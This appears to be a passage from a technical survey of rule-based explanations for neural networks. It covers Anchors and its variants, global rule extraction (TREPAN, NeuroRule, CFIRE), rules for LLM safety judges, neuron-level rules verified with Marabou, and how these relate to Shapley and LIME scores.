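### Realistic replacements for image patches

*GANchors* (David, Keane and Noh, 2019) replaced the collages with images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. To make each copy, the method starts from a different random list, so that the copies vary, and adjusts the list until the generated picture roughly matches the original inside the anchor's patches. It then pastes the original patches onto the generated picture.

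They tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier with 99% accuracy, using one image of each digit, three runs per image and 15 patches per image. To speed up the search, they also trained a second network, an encoder, to suggest good starting lists.

| How the free patches are filled | Precision | Patches in the anchor | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pasted pictures** | 0.982 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
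| **GAN** | 0.987 | 1.87 | 4.46 |
| **GAN with encoder** | 0.993 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

The anchors became less than half as large, with slightly higher precision. But this doesn't show that they are better explanations, because each precision was measured on a different set of copies. If the anchor contains a curve that occurs only in a handwritten 2, the GAN can fill in the rest only with other parts of a 2. The classifier then predicts "2" on every copy, even if it relies on the parts the GAN added and ignores the curve. David and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the explanation, since a patch may be in the anchor only because it correlates with the pixels that matter. Conditional SHAP values have the same problem when they give credit to a feature the model never uses.

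The method also needs a GAN that produces images like those in the training data. David and colleagues had one for celebrity faces, and the anchors for "smiling" or "not smiling" usually covered the mouth or the lower face. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, most available GANs required a label for each picture, and the researchers had trouble producing close enough matches when they chose the labels at random. Image generators have improved greatly since 2019, but a better generator would not remove the problem of correlated patches.

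### Long anchors and conflicting anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two situations in which anchors work poorly. One arises when a prediction is close to the boundary between two labels. Their example is a married blue-collar worker with a high-school education, for whom a model gives a probability of 0.57 that he earns more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to his data reverses the prediction. The anchor therefore needs nine of the twelve features:

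- country
- capital loss
- race
- relationship
- marital status
- age
- sex
- education
- occupation

The rule leaves only the type of employer, capital gains and working hours free. Hardly anyone else satisfies all nine conditions, and the rule shows little except that the case is close to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful here, because its scores at least show which features push the prediction in each direction. The same problem can arise when the model predicts a very rare label.

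The other difficulty is that two anchors, built from different inputs, may both apply to a new input and give different predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because each anchor has high precision and because their procedure for showing users several anchors favours sets with little overlap. If it happens, they recommend alerting the user and perhaps raising τ.

For tables, simple arithmetic limits how often two rules can conflict. Suppose two rules each have 95% precision on the same population of inputs. Whenever they conflict, at least one of them is wrong, so they can conflict on no more than 5% of the inputs that one rule covers plus 5% of those that the other covers. If each rule covers 10% of the population, they can conflict on at most 1% of it. But the copies that Anchors uses for tables are mixtures of rows, so a rule's precision on real rows may be lower than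 95%. The limit doesn't apply to sentences, because each anchor's precision refers to variations on a different sentence.

### What Anchors returns on simple text models

Researchers can check an explanation method by applying it to a model so simple that they know the correct explanation. Lopardo and colleagues did this for text, mostly with mathematical proofs. They studied an idealised version of Anchors that considers every possible rule, picks the shortest one with enough precision and breaks ties by choosing the most precise. This version can use shortness in place of coverage because, under the default settings, each extra word halves the probability that a copy satisfies the rule.

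The idealised anchor never includes a word that the model ignores. The released code sometimes returns an anchor containing such a word, because it works from estimated precisions.

Anchors can omit a word that the model requires if the word is repeated. Suppose that a model rates a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor is {very, good}, as it should be. If "very" occurs m times, the default copies remove each occurrence independently with probability one half, so at least one survives with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. This is also the precision of the shorter rule {good}. With four occurrences the precision is 93.75%, which is too low. With five it is 96.9%, so {good} becomes the anchor. Lopardo and colleagues saw the same change in most of 100 runs of the released code.

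By the definition, {good} is a correct anchor for that review, because almost every copy still contains "very". But a reader who applied it to "Food is good" would wrongly expect the model to rate that sentence as positive. LIME avoids this problem with repeated words because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) tests LIME and Anchors on a model that gives a positive rating if a review contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives each a positive weight, with the highest for "good". Anchors returns only {good}. This rule is true of the model, but Anchors returns the same rule for a model that checks only for "good", so the rule doesn't distinguish the two models.

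Anchors also leaves out evidence against a prediction. In a model where "good" has a weight of +5 and "love" a weight of −1, LIME gives both words a score, while the anchor contains only "good". Lopardo and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that, for models that add up word weights, the idealised anchor contains only words that favour the prediction. Words enter the anchor in order of their weight in the model multiplied by a measure of how rare they are in the training texts. The number of times a word occurs in the review doesn't affect this order, although it does affect the model's total.

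To test this on the released code, they trained models of this kind on three sets of reviews and compared each anchor with the words the theory predicts. They measured overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB film reviews. For reviews the model rated positive with a probability below 0.75, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59.

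The overlap is lower for confident predictions because many short rules then qualify. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, note that the released code does not look for the best one and in effect picks at random. The words in an anchor for a confident prediction may therefore not be the most important ones.

The same pattern appeared in neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. Near an input, a network behaves approximately like a weighted sum whose weights are its gradients, so Lopardo and colleagues used the gradients in place of the model's weights. With the 10-layer network, the average overlap was between 0.55 and 0.76 over all positive reviews, and between 0.69 and 0.83 over those with a probability below 0.75. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that anyone with access to the gradients could use them to get similar explanations much faster. This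 would lose one advantage of Anchors, which needs only the network's outputs.

Lopardo and Garreau also measured how often each method finds the words that contribute most to the output of a simple model. LIME did better than Anchors, whose average overlap with those words was only 0.22 on IMDB. The test favours LIME because LIME's scores are supposed to rank words by importance, while an anchor only has to contain enough words to keep the prediction the same. LIME was also clearly faster, averaging 0.73 seconds per IMDB review, while Anchors averaged 34 seconds and varied greatly from one review to the next.

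### Reusing earlier rules

Anchors spends most of its running time querying the network on altered copies of the input, so it is very slow when the network is slow. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reduces the number of queries by reusing work from earlier explanations. When it explains an input from scratch, it stores the input with an unfinished rule from the search that has a precision of about 0.8. Such a rule is still general enough to be useful for similar inputs.

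For a new input, MAnchors finds the most similar stored input. If the two are similar enough, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input. For example, a rule based on "best" in one review may become a rule based on "nice" in another. In an image, a patch showing a cat's ear may become the most similar patch in the new photograph. The method drops conditions that contribute little, then continues the ordinary search, adding conditions until the rule reaches a precision of 0.95.

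| Task and model | Anchors, seconds per input | MAnchors, seconds per input | Speedup | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income, random forest** | 8.51 | 4.02 | 2.11× | 54% |
| **Income, neural network** | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| **Income, boosted trees** | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |
| **Film reviews, random forest** | 32.10 | 18.92 | 1.69× | 32% |
| **Film reviews, Llama 3 (8B)** | 513.06 | 58.70 | 8.74× | 87% |
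| **Photographs, YOLOv8** | 61.34 | 31.91 | 1.92× | 47% |

The largest speedup was for Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, where an explanation took about one minute instead of eight and a half. The rules became slightly worse, with their average length rising from 4.34 to 5.39 words and their coverage falling from 0.10 to 0.09. With another language model, Gemma 2, the speedups were 4.56× on film reviews and 2.91× on news articles, and coverage on the film reviews fell from 0.17 to 0.13.

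Yu and colleagues ran both methods with δ = 0.6, which they describe as the default for Anchors, but the 2018 paper gives 0.05. If δ has the same meaning in both papers, their setting requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the target precision, instead of 95%. The comparison is still fair, but both methods would need more samples at 0.05, and the speedup could differ. With reuse, the anchor for an input can also depend on which inputs the method explained before it.

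## How rules for many inputs are drawn from a trained network

Each anchor is built around one input, so a collection of anchors doesn't automatically explain the whole network. To explain the whole network, researchers have trained simple models to imitate it, merged explanations of many single inputs, or looked for conditions on its neurons.

### Imitating the network's outputs

Imitation uses the network only to label inputs. Researchers feed it many inputs, record its predictions, and train a decision tree or a set of rules on those predictions instead of the true labels. A decision tree is a series of tests on features, and each path from the first test to a final label is a rule.

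TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, is an early example. An ordinary tree learner divides its training examples at every test, so it chooses the tests far down the tree from very few examples. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating as many new inputs as it needs. Before it chooses a test, it generates inputs that meet all the earlier conditions on the same path and gets the network's label for each. To extend the tree where this should help most, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach each unfinished branch by the share of those on which the branch disagrees with the network, then extends the branch with the largest product. A user who wants a short explanation can therefore stop early and still have a reasonable tree.

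TREPAN can also use "m-of-n" tests, which pass if at least m of their n conditions hold. Craven's five-feature network needs three rules for an exact description, but they amount to two tests. Feature 1 must be true, and at least two of three other conditions must hold (feature 2 is true, feature 3 is true, feature 5 is false). A tree that tests one feature at a time needs six tests for the same network. However, m-of-n tests can be harder to understand. Someone can work through "two of three" in their head, but there are 126 ways to meet exactly five of nine conditions.

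*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm instead of a tree learner. The algorithm keeps a population of 100 rule sets and scores each by how often it gives the same output as the network. Over 200 generations, it recombines the better rule sets and makes random changes to their conditions. When a rule set is applied to an input, each rule whose conditions hold adds a weight to one label, and the label with the largest total becomes the output. A reader therefore can't rely on one rule alone, because other rules may outweigh it.

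Kodavanti and colleagues tested NeuroRule on small networks trained on tables of breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. When the algorithm optimised only for agreement with the network, the rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and how much of it was used for training. Adding brevity as a second goal cut the averages to between 1.5 and 14 conditions and hardly changed accuracy. On one version of the heart data, for example, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.3%.

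However, these accuracy figures are measured against the true labels, and the paper's results don't include how often the rule sets agree with the network. The difference matters most for inputs with extreme values, which the researchers kept out of the network's training. On one such set of heart patients, the network was correct on 71.9% and the longer rule sets on 85.7%, so the rules must have disagreed with the network on at least 13.8% of these patients. Kodavanti and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the rules capture general principles in the data, but the disagreement makes the rules a worse explanation of the network.

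How well rules imitate a network also depends on which inputs the network labels. Kodavanti and colleagues tried to extract rules without the original data by drawing each feature at random from its range. On the heart data above, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. They suggest that the network behaves poorly where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced this behaviour. If so, the rules may have become better imitations over the full range of inputs while becoming less accurate on real patients, but accuracy on the true labels can't show whether the imitation improved.

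Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same features as the network. The earlier model squares y and ignores x, but if x is 5 only when y is 5 in the data, a tree can predict the output of 25 by testing x alone. The tree would match the model on every row but mislead anyone who wanted to know how changing x affects the output.

Photographs are also difficult because a tree over raw pixels would test, for example, whether one particular pixel is brighter than 87. If a dog in the photograph were slightly further to the left, the photograph might no longer pass the same tests. Kodavanti and colleagues leave images to future work.

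### Combining explanations of single inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues propose describing a network more broadly by computing an anchor for each of many inputs and then choosing K of them. They first choose the anchor that covers the most inputs, then repeatedly add the one that covers the most inputs still uncovered. An anchor never adds more coverage later in this process than it would have added earlier, a property called submodularity, so this greedy method always covers at least 63% as many inputs as the best possible set of K anchors. But a set with high coverage can still lack a rule for a rare label, and the user has to set K without knowing how many rules are needed to describe the network.

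CFIRE starts from attributions instead of anchors. It builds its rules in five steps:

1. It sorts the inputs by the network's prediction and handles each label separately.
2. It computes an attribution for every input and keeps the features that account for more than 1% of the total absolute score.
3. It finds sets of features that matter together on at least 1% of the label's inputs.
4. For each set, it takes the inputs on which all of those features matter and finds the smallest range of each feature that includes them. Together the ranges form a box. If the box also contains inputs with other predictions, a small decision tree cuts it into smaller boxes that exclude most of them.
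5. It chooses boxes greedily, aiming to cover all of the label's inputs with as few as possible. Each box becomes a rule.

The third step could produce many sets, because every subset of a qualifying set also qualifies, and ten features that matter together have 1,023 non-empty subsets. CFIRE therefore keeps only "closed" sets, where adding any other feature would reduce the number of inputs on which all the set's features matter. If debt matters on every input where income matters, {income} isn't closed, and CFIRE uses {income, debt} instead. This shortens the list without losing information about which features matter together, and it makes the resulting boxes more specific.

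Müller and colleagues give an example from a network that predicts whether people donated blood in a certain period. CFIRE found two rules:

- **No donation:** the total amount donated so far is between 250 and 4,250.
- **Donation:** the last donation was more than one and up to four months ago, and the total amount is between 1,250 and 8,500.

Someone who gave blood three months ago and has donated 2,000 in total satisfies both rules. In such cases CFIRE follows the rule with the more accurate box. Someone who has donated 10,000 satisfies neither, because CFIRE never extends a range beyond the inputs it has seen. Müller and colleagues consider this an advantage over Anchors, whose ranges often have no upper or lower limit.

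These rules came from LIME scores. When CFIRE used integrated gradients on the same network, the rule for "no donation" required a last donation within 23 months and a first donation between 2 and 98 months ago, and the rule for "donation" required only a total above 4,625 and up to 8,500. The time since the last donation now appears in the rule for the opposite label, yet the two rule sets agree with the network about equally well. To choose a rule set, CFIRE tries KernelSHAP, LIME and integrated gradients and keeps the one that agrees most with the network on the inputs it was given, but this doesn't show which one describes what the network bases its predictions on.

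To compare CFIRE with Anchors, Müller and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 14 tabular datasets. They allowed Anchors as many rules as CFIRE had used, then ran it again with no limit. The table shows results for four of the datasets. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

| Dataset | CFIRE: F1 (rules) | Anchors, same limit: F1 (rules) | Anchors, no limit: F1 (rules) |
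|---|---|---|---|
| **Home credit** | 0.86 (14) | 0.56 (14) | 0.89 (68) |
| **Spam** | 0.87 (9) | 0.45 (9) | 0.76 (22) |
| **Wine** | 0.66 (4) | 0.50 (4) | 0.87 (10) |
| **Dry beans** | 0.91 (35) | 0.80 (35) | 0.87 (64) |

When Anchors was limited to as many rules as CFIRE, CFIRE had the higher average F1 on 13 of the 14 datasets. Without the limit, Anchors had the higher average F1 on eight. Anchors with the limit also failed on 564 of the 700 networks, either because some label had no rule or because the rules were no more precise than chance. Without the limit it failed on 65, and CFIRE failed on 13.

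The equal limit somewhat favors CFIRE because it is the number of rules that suited CFIRE. CFIRE could also use any of three attribution methods for each network, while Anchors had one attempt. These advantages less easily explain the difference in running time. On the spam data, CFIRE took about three minutes, including all three sets of attributions, and Anchors took just over two hours.

Rules can also be built from other local explanations. For networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) first finds a smallest sufficient set of features for each node, then trains decision trees on those sets. The trees generalise from the local explanations but lack the guarantee that comes with each one.

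### Rules for language models used as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge text, for example to decide whether a prompt is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from two such judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard. The conditions in these rules are short descriptions such as "distressing imagery", because single words would miss much of a prompt's meaning.

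The first part of the method, CLoVE, explains one decision. In one example, the judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. A separate language model proposes reasons for each label. LIME then finds the words that mattered, which here were "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. A language model discards any reason that these words don't support. The resulting explanation is that the prompt is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

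The second part, GloVE, merges many such explanations. It groups similar reasons, asks a language model for possible names for each group, and uses a scoring tool to check which name the most reasons imply. It then replaces those reasons with the name and repeats the process. Merging keeps the links between reasons for and against a label, so the final rules have the form "harmful if A, despite B or C". GloVE applies such a rule only when A and at least one of B and C are present. Oddly, a prompt with A and nothing in its favour doesn't satisfy the rule.

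Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that finds important words and trains a decision tree on them. The table shows how often each method's rules gave the same label as the judge.

| Set of prompts | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentHarm** | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| **BeaverTails** | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
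| **HarmBench** | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| **OpenAIMod** | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| **SafeRLHF** | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| **SimpleSafetyTests** | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| **XSTest** | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

The highest figures, for HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are less impressive than they look because both datasets consist of harmful requests. A rule that labelled everything harmful would agree with a competent judge nearly all the time. XSTest is harder because it also includes safe prompts that look harmful. GloVE's rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of XSTest prompts and LlamaGuard on only 60%.

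GELPE's lead on LlamaGuard is also misleading on some datasets. On XSTest, GELPE agreed with the judge slightly more often than GloVE did, but its F1 was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for GloVE, probably because GELPE's rules almost never predicted one of the two labels.

The rules depend on several models besides the judge. When Gajcin and colleagues removed the tool that checks the names, agreement with Granite Guardian on AgentHarm fell from 88% to 5%, but agreement with LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod rose from 56% to 73%. A wrong rule may therefore come from a poor name or summary, even if the judge behaves consistently.

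### Reading rules from neurons

Rules that cover many photographs can use conditions on neurons instead of superpixels. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding such rules in a network. The method later became a tool, which *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes.

Prophecy runs the network on many inputs and records the activations at one layer, either as numbers or as "on" (above zero) and "off". It labels each input, usually with the network's prediction, and grows a decision tree whose tests are conditions on the activations. It keeps only the paths to pure leaves, where every training input has the same label, and turns each path into a rule. It then evaluates the rules on new inputs.

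The 2019 paper illustrates this with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. In its first layer, neuron A is on when x₁ − x₂ is positive, and neuron B is on when x₁ + x₂ is positive.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neuron A | Neuron B | Network predicts class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0, −1)** | on | off | yes |
| **(1, −1)** | on | off | yes |
| **(1, 0)** | on | on | yes |
| **(4, 3)** | on | on | no |
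| **(0, 1)** | off | on | no |

The tree gives the rule "if A is on and B is off, the network predicts class 1". No on/off rule covers (1, 0), because (4, 3) turns on the same neurons and gets a different prediction. Newer versions of Prophecy can also use thresholds on activation values. These could separate the two inputs, since B's activation is 1 for (1, 0) and 7 for (4, 3).

Feature-Guided Analysis, a related method, labels images by a property that people can name, such as whether a handwritten digit contains a straight line. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, explain it with an example tree. One of its paths gives this rule:

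If neuron 31 in layer 1 is at most 4.32 and neuron 45 in layer 1 is at most 1.94, the image has the property.

In their worked example, 4,000 test images have the property and 3,203 don't. The rule holds for 2,900 of the first group and 31 of the second, so its precision is 98.9% and its recall is 72.5%. A second path covers the remaining 1,100 images with the property and 221 without it. Each image follows only one path, so the recalls of the two rules add up. Formica and colleagues use this to join rules with "or" into ensembles that apply to more inputs. In this example, the joint rule would have 100% recall and 94.1% precision.

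The two methods can lead to different conclusions from the same neurons. A Prophecy rule about predictions describes what the network does, whereas a Feature-Guided Analysis rule describes what the image shows, with its precision measured against human-assigned labels. A rule for straight lines shows that the neurons carry information about them, but the network might not use that information to classify the digit.

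Gopinath and colleagues give three example rules from a network that classifies images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. All three have 100% precision on the training images because Prophecy keeps only pure leaves.

| Conclusion | Conditions | Neurons in the layer | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctly classified as 2** | 15 (on/off) | 32 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
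| **Correctly classified as 5** | 12 (thresholds) | 10 | 100% | 78.2% |
| **Misclassified** | 7 (thresholds) | 32 | 80.0% | 30.0% |

The rule for 5 looks the best but explains the least. Its layer has ten neurons, apparently one for each digit's score. The rule requires neuron 5 to be above 2,202.6, neuron 9 to be at most 2,664, and the other eight to be below 2,202.6. It therefore does little more than restate that the network predicts 5 when the score for 5 is high and the others are low. The 2019 paper warned that a rule from a layer too close to the output can be uninteresting for this reason. The rule for 2 comes from an earlier layer and may reveal more about how the network recognises the digit, but it applies to fewer than a fifth of the correctly classified 2s.

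A tree can also find patterns that exist only in its training data. Gopinath and colleagues applied Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to find rules that predict when it correctly distinguishes cars from trucks. They had 497 images and 263,168 activations per image, so many that some will separate the training images by chance. Their rule for correct classifications had 100% precision on the training images and 67.0% on test images.

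Judging by the published counts, these rules may not have the potential that Gopinath and colleagues see in them. By those counts, CLIP classified about 100 of 149 test images correctly (67.1%), so a rule for correct classifications that picked images at random would have had 67.1% precision. The rule for incorrect classifications had 36.4% precision, compared with about 33% for random picks, and it applied to only 11 test images.

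### Proving a neuron rule

A rule with high precision on test images may still have exceptions among images that nobody has tried. If the network is small enough, a program called a solver can search for these exceptions mathematically.

The network with neurons A and B is small enough to check by hand. When A is on and B is off, the second layer receives a positive number from A and zero from B. The weights then always make the score for class 1 positive and the score for the other class negative. The rule is therefore true for every input, and A being on and B being off are jointly sufficient for the prediction.

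For larger networks, Prophecy uses a solver called Marabou. To test the rule for digit 5, it runs nine separate queries, one for each rival digit. Each query searches for an input that satisfies the rule's conditions but gets a higher score for the rival than for 5. Such an input is a counterexample. If Marabou proves that none exists, the network can't choose that rival over 5 under those conditions. Marabou may also run out of time before it finds a counterexample or proves that there is none.

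The conditions in these questions are narrower than the rule itself. Prophecy records the lowest and highest values of each pixel, and of each neuron in the rule's layer, among the training images that satisfy the rule. Marabou then searches only within these limits. If none of those images has ink in a certain corner, a new image with a speck of ink there could satisfy the rule, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

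If any of the nine questions remains unresolved or produces a counterexample, Prophecy narrows the search further. It first fixes each neuron in the layer at its value for a single training image, while still letting the pixels vary within their limits. If that also fails, it fixes the pixels too. This last attempt always succeeds because it covers only that one image, which the network is already known to classify correctly. A report that Prophecy "proved" a rule therefore means little unless it includes the stage at which the proof succeeded.

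The rule for digit 5 passed at the first stage in 15 seconds, probably because it nearly restates the prediction. For digit 2, the first stage ruled out the digits 4 to 9, but Marabou timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes. The partial result is still useful because it guarantees that no image within the limits will be mistaken for, say, a 7.

Marabou checks only what the network predicts, so a proof also doesn't show that the predictions are correct. The 94.7% test precision of the rule for 2, however, counts only images that the network correctly classified as 2. An image of a 7 that the network labels "2" lowers this precision but isn't a counterexample for Marabou.

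The 2019 version narrowed its rules differently. After a counterexample, it added conditions for every neuron in the layer that was always on or always off among the training inputs satisfying the rule. If this wasn't enough, it fixed the on/off state of the entire layer to match one input. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a collision-avoidance network for drones. One rule for the advice "clear of conflict" held for 109,417 of about 384,000 inputs. To prove a narrower version of it, they had to fix the on/off states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

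That narrower rule still helped prove that the network gives this advice for a certain range of distances, angles and speeds. Showing that every input in the range satisfies the neuron rule took two minutes, and showing that the rule guarantees the advice took five. A direct proof took 31 minutes.

### What a reader can check

A person can check a rule over input features without the network. A loan applicant can see whether their income falls in the stated range, and a lawyer can see whether the rule mentions gender. Specialists can judge whether the rule makes sense. In the drone study, Gopinath and colleagues translated some neuron conditions into ranges of distance, angle and speed, and experts confirmed that the rules were valid. Under one rule, the network should advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is between 31,900 and 37,976 away and the angles and speeds are within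 certain limits.

Such translations cover much less than the original rule. A condition on a late layer can correspond to many separate regions of the input space, and each region may contain only a few of the inputs that satisfy the rule. Gopinath and colleagues used a sample of inputs satisfying the "clear of conflict" rule to derive 3,600 separate input rules, which they then proved. That is too many for anyone to read as an explanation, and for images each rule would be a long list of conditions on pixels.

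By contrast, a reader can't tell by looking at a photograph whether neuron 31 is below 4.32, and has to run the network up to that layer to find out. The check is then exact and takes almost no time. A neuron rule also refers to quantities that the network computes, while a tree trained only to imitate the network's outputs may not. The reader can be sure that the rule applies to a photograph but still not know what that photograph has in common with the others that satisfy it.

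One way to interpret a neuron rule is to look at many images that satisfy it and guess what they share, but the guess may be wrong. Another is to replace the neurons with named concepts. For a single input, a solver can also trace the rule back to the input features. It starts with all the input's values fixed and frees them one at a time, as long as the values still fixed guarantee the rule. In the drone network, this showed that for one combination of distance and angles, the speeds of both aircraft made no difference to the advice. The result is a readable sufficient condition, but, like an anchor, it comes from one input.

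## What a rule says that a set of scores does not

Two networks can have the same feature scores for an image even though they follow different rules. In an invented example, two networks decide whether a photograph shows a husky using only three yes/no features: snow, pointed ears and thick fur. Network 1 predicts "husky" if there is snow, or if there are both pointed ears and thick fur. Network 2 predicts "husky" if there is snow and at least one of the other two features.

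| Features present | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 |
| **Ears** | 0 | 0 |
| **Fur** | 0 | 0 |
| **Ears and fur** | 1 | 0 |
| **Snow** | 1 | 0 |
| **Snow and ears** | 1 | 1 |
| **Snow and fur** | 1 | 1 |
| **All three** | 1 | 1 |

The photograph to explain has all three features, and the baseline has none. A feature's Shapley value here is the fraction of the six possible orders of adding the features in which adding that feature changes the output from 0 to 1. In network 1, snow changes the output when it comes first or second, but not when it comes last, because ears and fur are then already enough. That is four orders out of six, so snow scores 2/3. Ears change the output only in the order fur, ears, snow, so they score 1/6, and so does fur. In network 2, snow changes the output when it comes second or third, which is again four orders out of six. Ears change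 it only in the order snow, ears, fur, and fur only in the order snow, fur, ears. Both networks therefore give snow 2/3 and ears and fur 1/6 each.

Fitting a weighted sum to the eight rows, with every row counting equally, gives a similar result. Each score is then the average output with the feature minus the average without it. For snow, this is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 in network 1 and 3/4 − 0 = 3/4 in network 2. For ears and for fur, it is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 in network 1 and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 in network 2. The two fits differ only in their starting values, 0 and −1/4, which an attribution map doesn't display.

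LIME's default weights for images would distinguish the networks, because they give more weight to nearly complete copies. Snow would score about 0.46 in network 1 and 0.99 in network 2, while ears and fur would score between 0.22 and 0.23 in both. But these scores are easy to misread, since snow scores lower in the network where it is enough by itself for the prediction "husky". Near the complete image, a score mostly reflects what happens when a feature is removed, and removing the snow changes the prediction only in network 2.

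### What the rules add

The rule "if there is snow, the network predicts husky" applies to four of the eight combinations. If all eight are equally likely, its coverage is 1/2 for both networks. Its precision is 1 for network 1 but 3/4 for network 2, which doesn't predict "husky" for snow alone. With a precision threshold of 0.95, Anchors should return {snow} for network 1. For network 2, Anchors has to add ears or fur, which raises the precision to 1 and cuts the coverage to 1/4.

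A rule therefore shows which features are enough together. Someone who sees the scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 might guess that snow is enough on its own because it has most of the total, but this is true of only one of the two networks.

The conditions also determine which other inputs the rule applies to. Anyone can check whether a new photograph contains snow. The score of 2/3 applies only to one photograph and one baseline, and it doesn't show how much snow would matter in a photograph without ears. The word "not" caused the same problem in the film reviews.

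Finally, a rule can turn out to be false. One snowy photograph that network 1 doesn't label "husky" would refute the claim that snow is sufficient. Refuting a claim of 95% precision takes a sample of photographs, but the procedure is equally clear. It is harder to say what would refute a score. The fit for network 1 predicts an output of 0.75 for snow alone, but the true output is 1. The weighted sum therefore imitates the network imperfectly, yet the score of 3/4 is still the correct difference between the two averages.

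### What the scores add

Rules leave out how strongly each feature counts. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives an example that uses a simple probability model instead of a neural network. The model estimates a student's probability of admission from four yes/no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having a good grade average. It admits the student if that probability is at least 0.5.

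One of the model's rules is that a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has good grades gets in. The rule doesn't show how much each of these three conditions matters. A good grade average multiplies the odds of admission by about 260, while passing the exam multiplies them by only about 4. Scores for the logarithm of the odds would show this difference.

Scores and probabilities can also show how close a prediction is to the boundary between two labels. Work experience and good grades are enough for admission, and an applicant with only these two has a 0.91 probability of admission. Work experience, a first application and a passed exam are also enough, but an applicant with only these three has a probability of 0.56. Both rules have perfect precision, but neither shows that the second applicant was barely admitted. Anchors indicates this only indirectly, by producing an unusually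 long rule like the one for the married worker's income.

### What suffices and what must change

Researchers in formal explanation separate two questions about a prediction: which features are enough to guarantee it, and which features would have to change for it to change. Let x be the input and f the network. A set A of features is an abductive explanation of f(x) if

for every input z: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in A, then f(z) = f(x)

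and no smaller set within A has this property. Shih and colleagues call such a set a prime-implicant explanation. They describe an anchor as its probabilistic version.

A set C of features is a contrastive explanation if

there is an input z with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i outside C, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

and, again, no smaller set within C has this property. For the husky photograph, the explanations are as follows.

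| | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Network 1** | {snow}, {ears, fur} | {snow, ears}, {snow, fur} |
| **Network 2** | {snow, ears}, {snow, fur} | {snow}, {ears, fur} |

The two networks have the same sets with their roles swapped, which is also why their Shapley values match. The feature that changes network 1's output in one ordering of the features also changes network 2's output in the reverse ordering, so averaging over all orderings gives each feature the same value in both networks.

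Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation of the same prediction. If the two shared none, changing the features in the contrastive explanation would leave a sufficient set untouched, so the prediction couldn't change. This gives a useful test of published explanations, because a contrastive and an abductive explanation of the same prediction can't both be correct if they have no features in common.

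An abductive explanation can't lose any of its features, but another one may still be shorter. A student with all four qualifications has three abductive explanations:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam
- a first application, a passed exam and good grades

Losing any two of the four qualifications leads to rejection, unless the two are the first application and the passed exam. The other five pairs are the contrastive explanations.

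A complete list of these sets contains much more information than a list of scores, but it can be too long to read. Shih and colleagues also explained a model that predicts the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 abductive explanations, the shortest of which had nine votes. They could list them all because they had converted the model into a diagram with 630 nodes, which made the explanations easy to find, but nobody can do this for a large image classifier.

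### Comparisons on models with known logic

Anchors avoids the long list by returning only one set, which can leave out others. The model from Lopardo and Garreau that checks for "good", or for both "not" and "bad", has the same form as network 1. The anchor {good} leaves out {not, bad}, which is also sufficient, while LIME's three weights don't show that "good" is sufficient on its own.

Another test used a model that requires either both "not" and "bad" or both "very" and "good". When a review contains all four words, LIME gives them equal weights. It would do the same if the model required all four together, so the weights don't reveal the pairs. An anchor can reveal one pair, unless the review repeats one of those two words so often that the anchor omits it.

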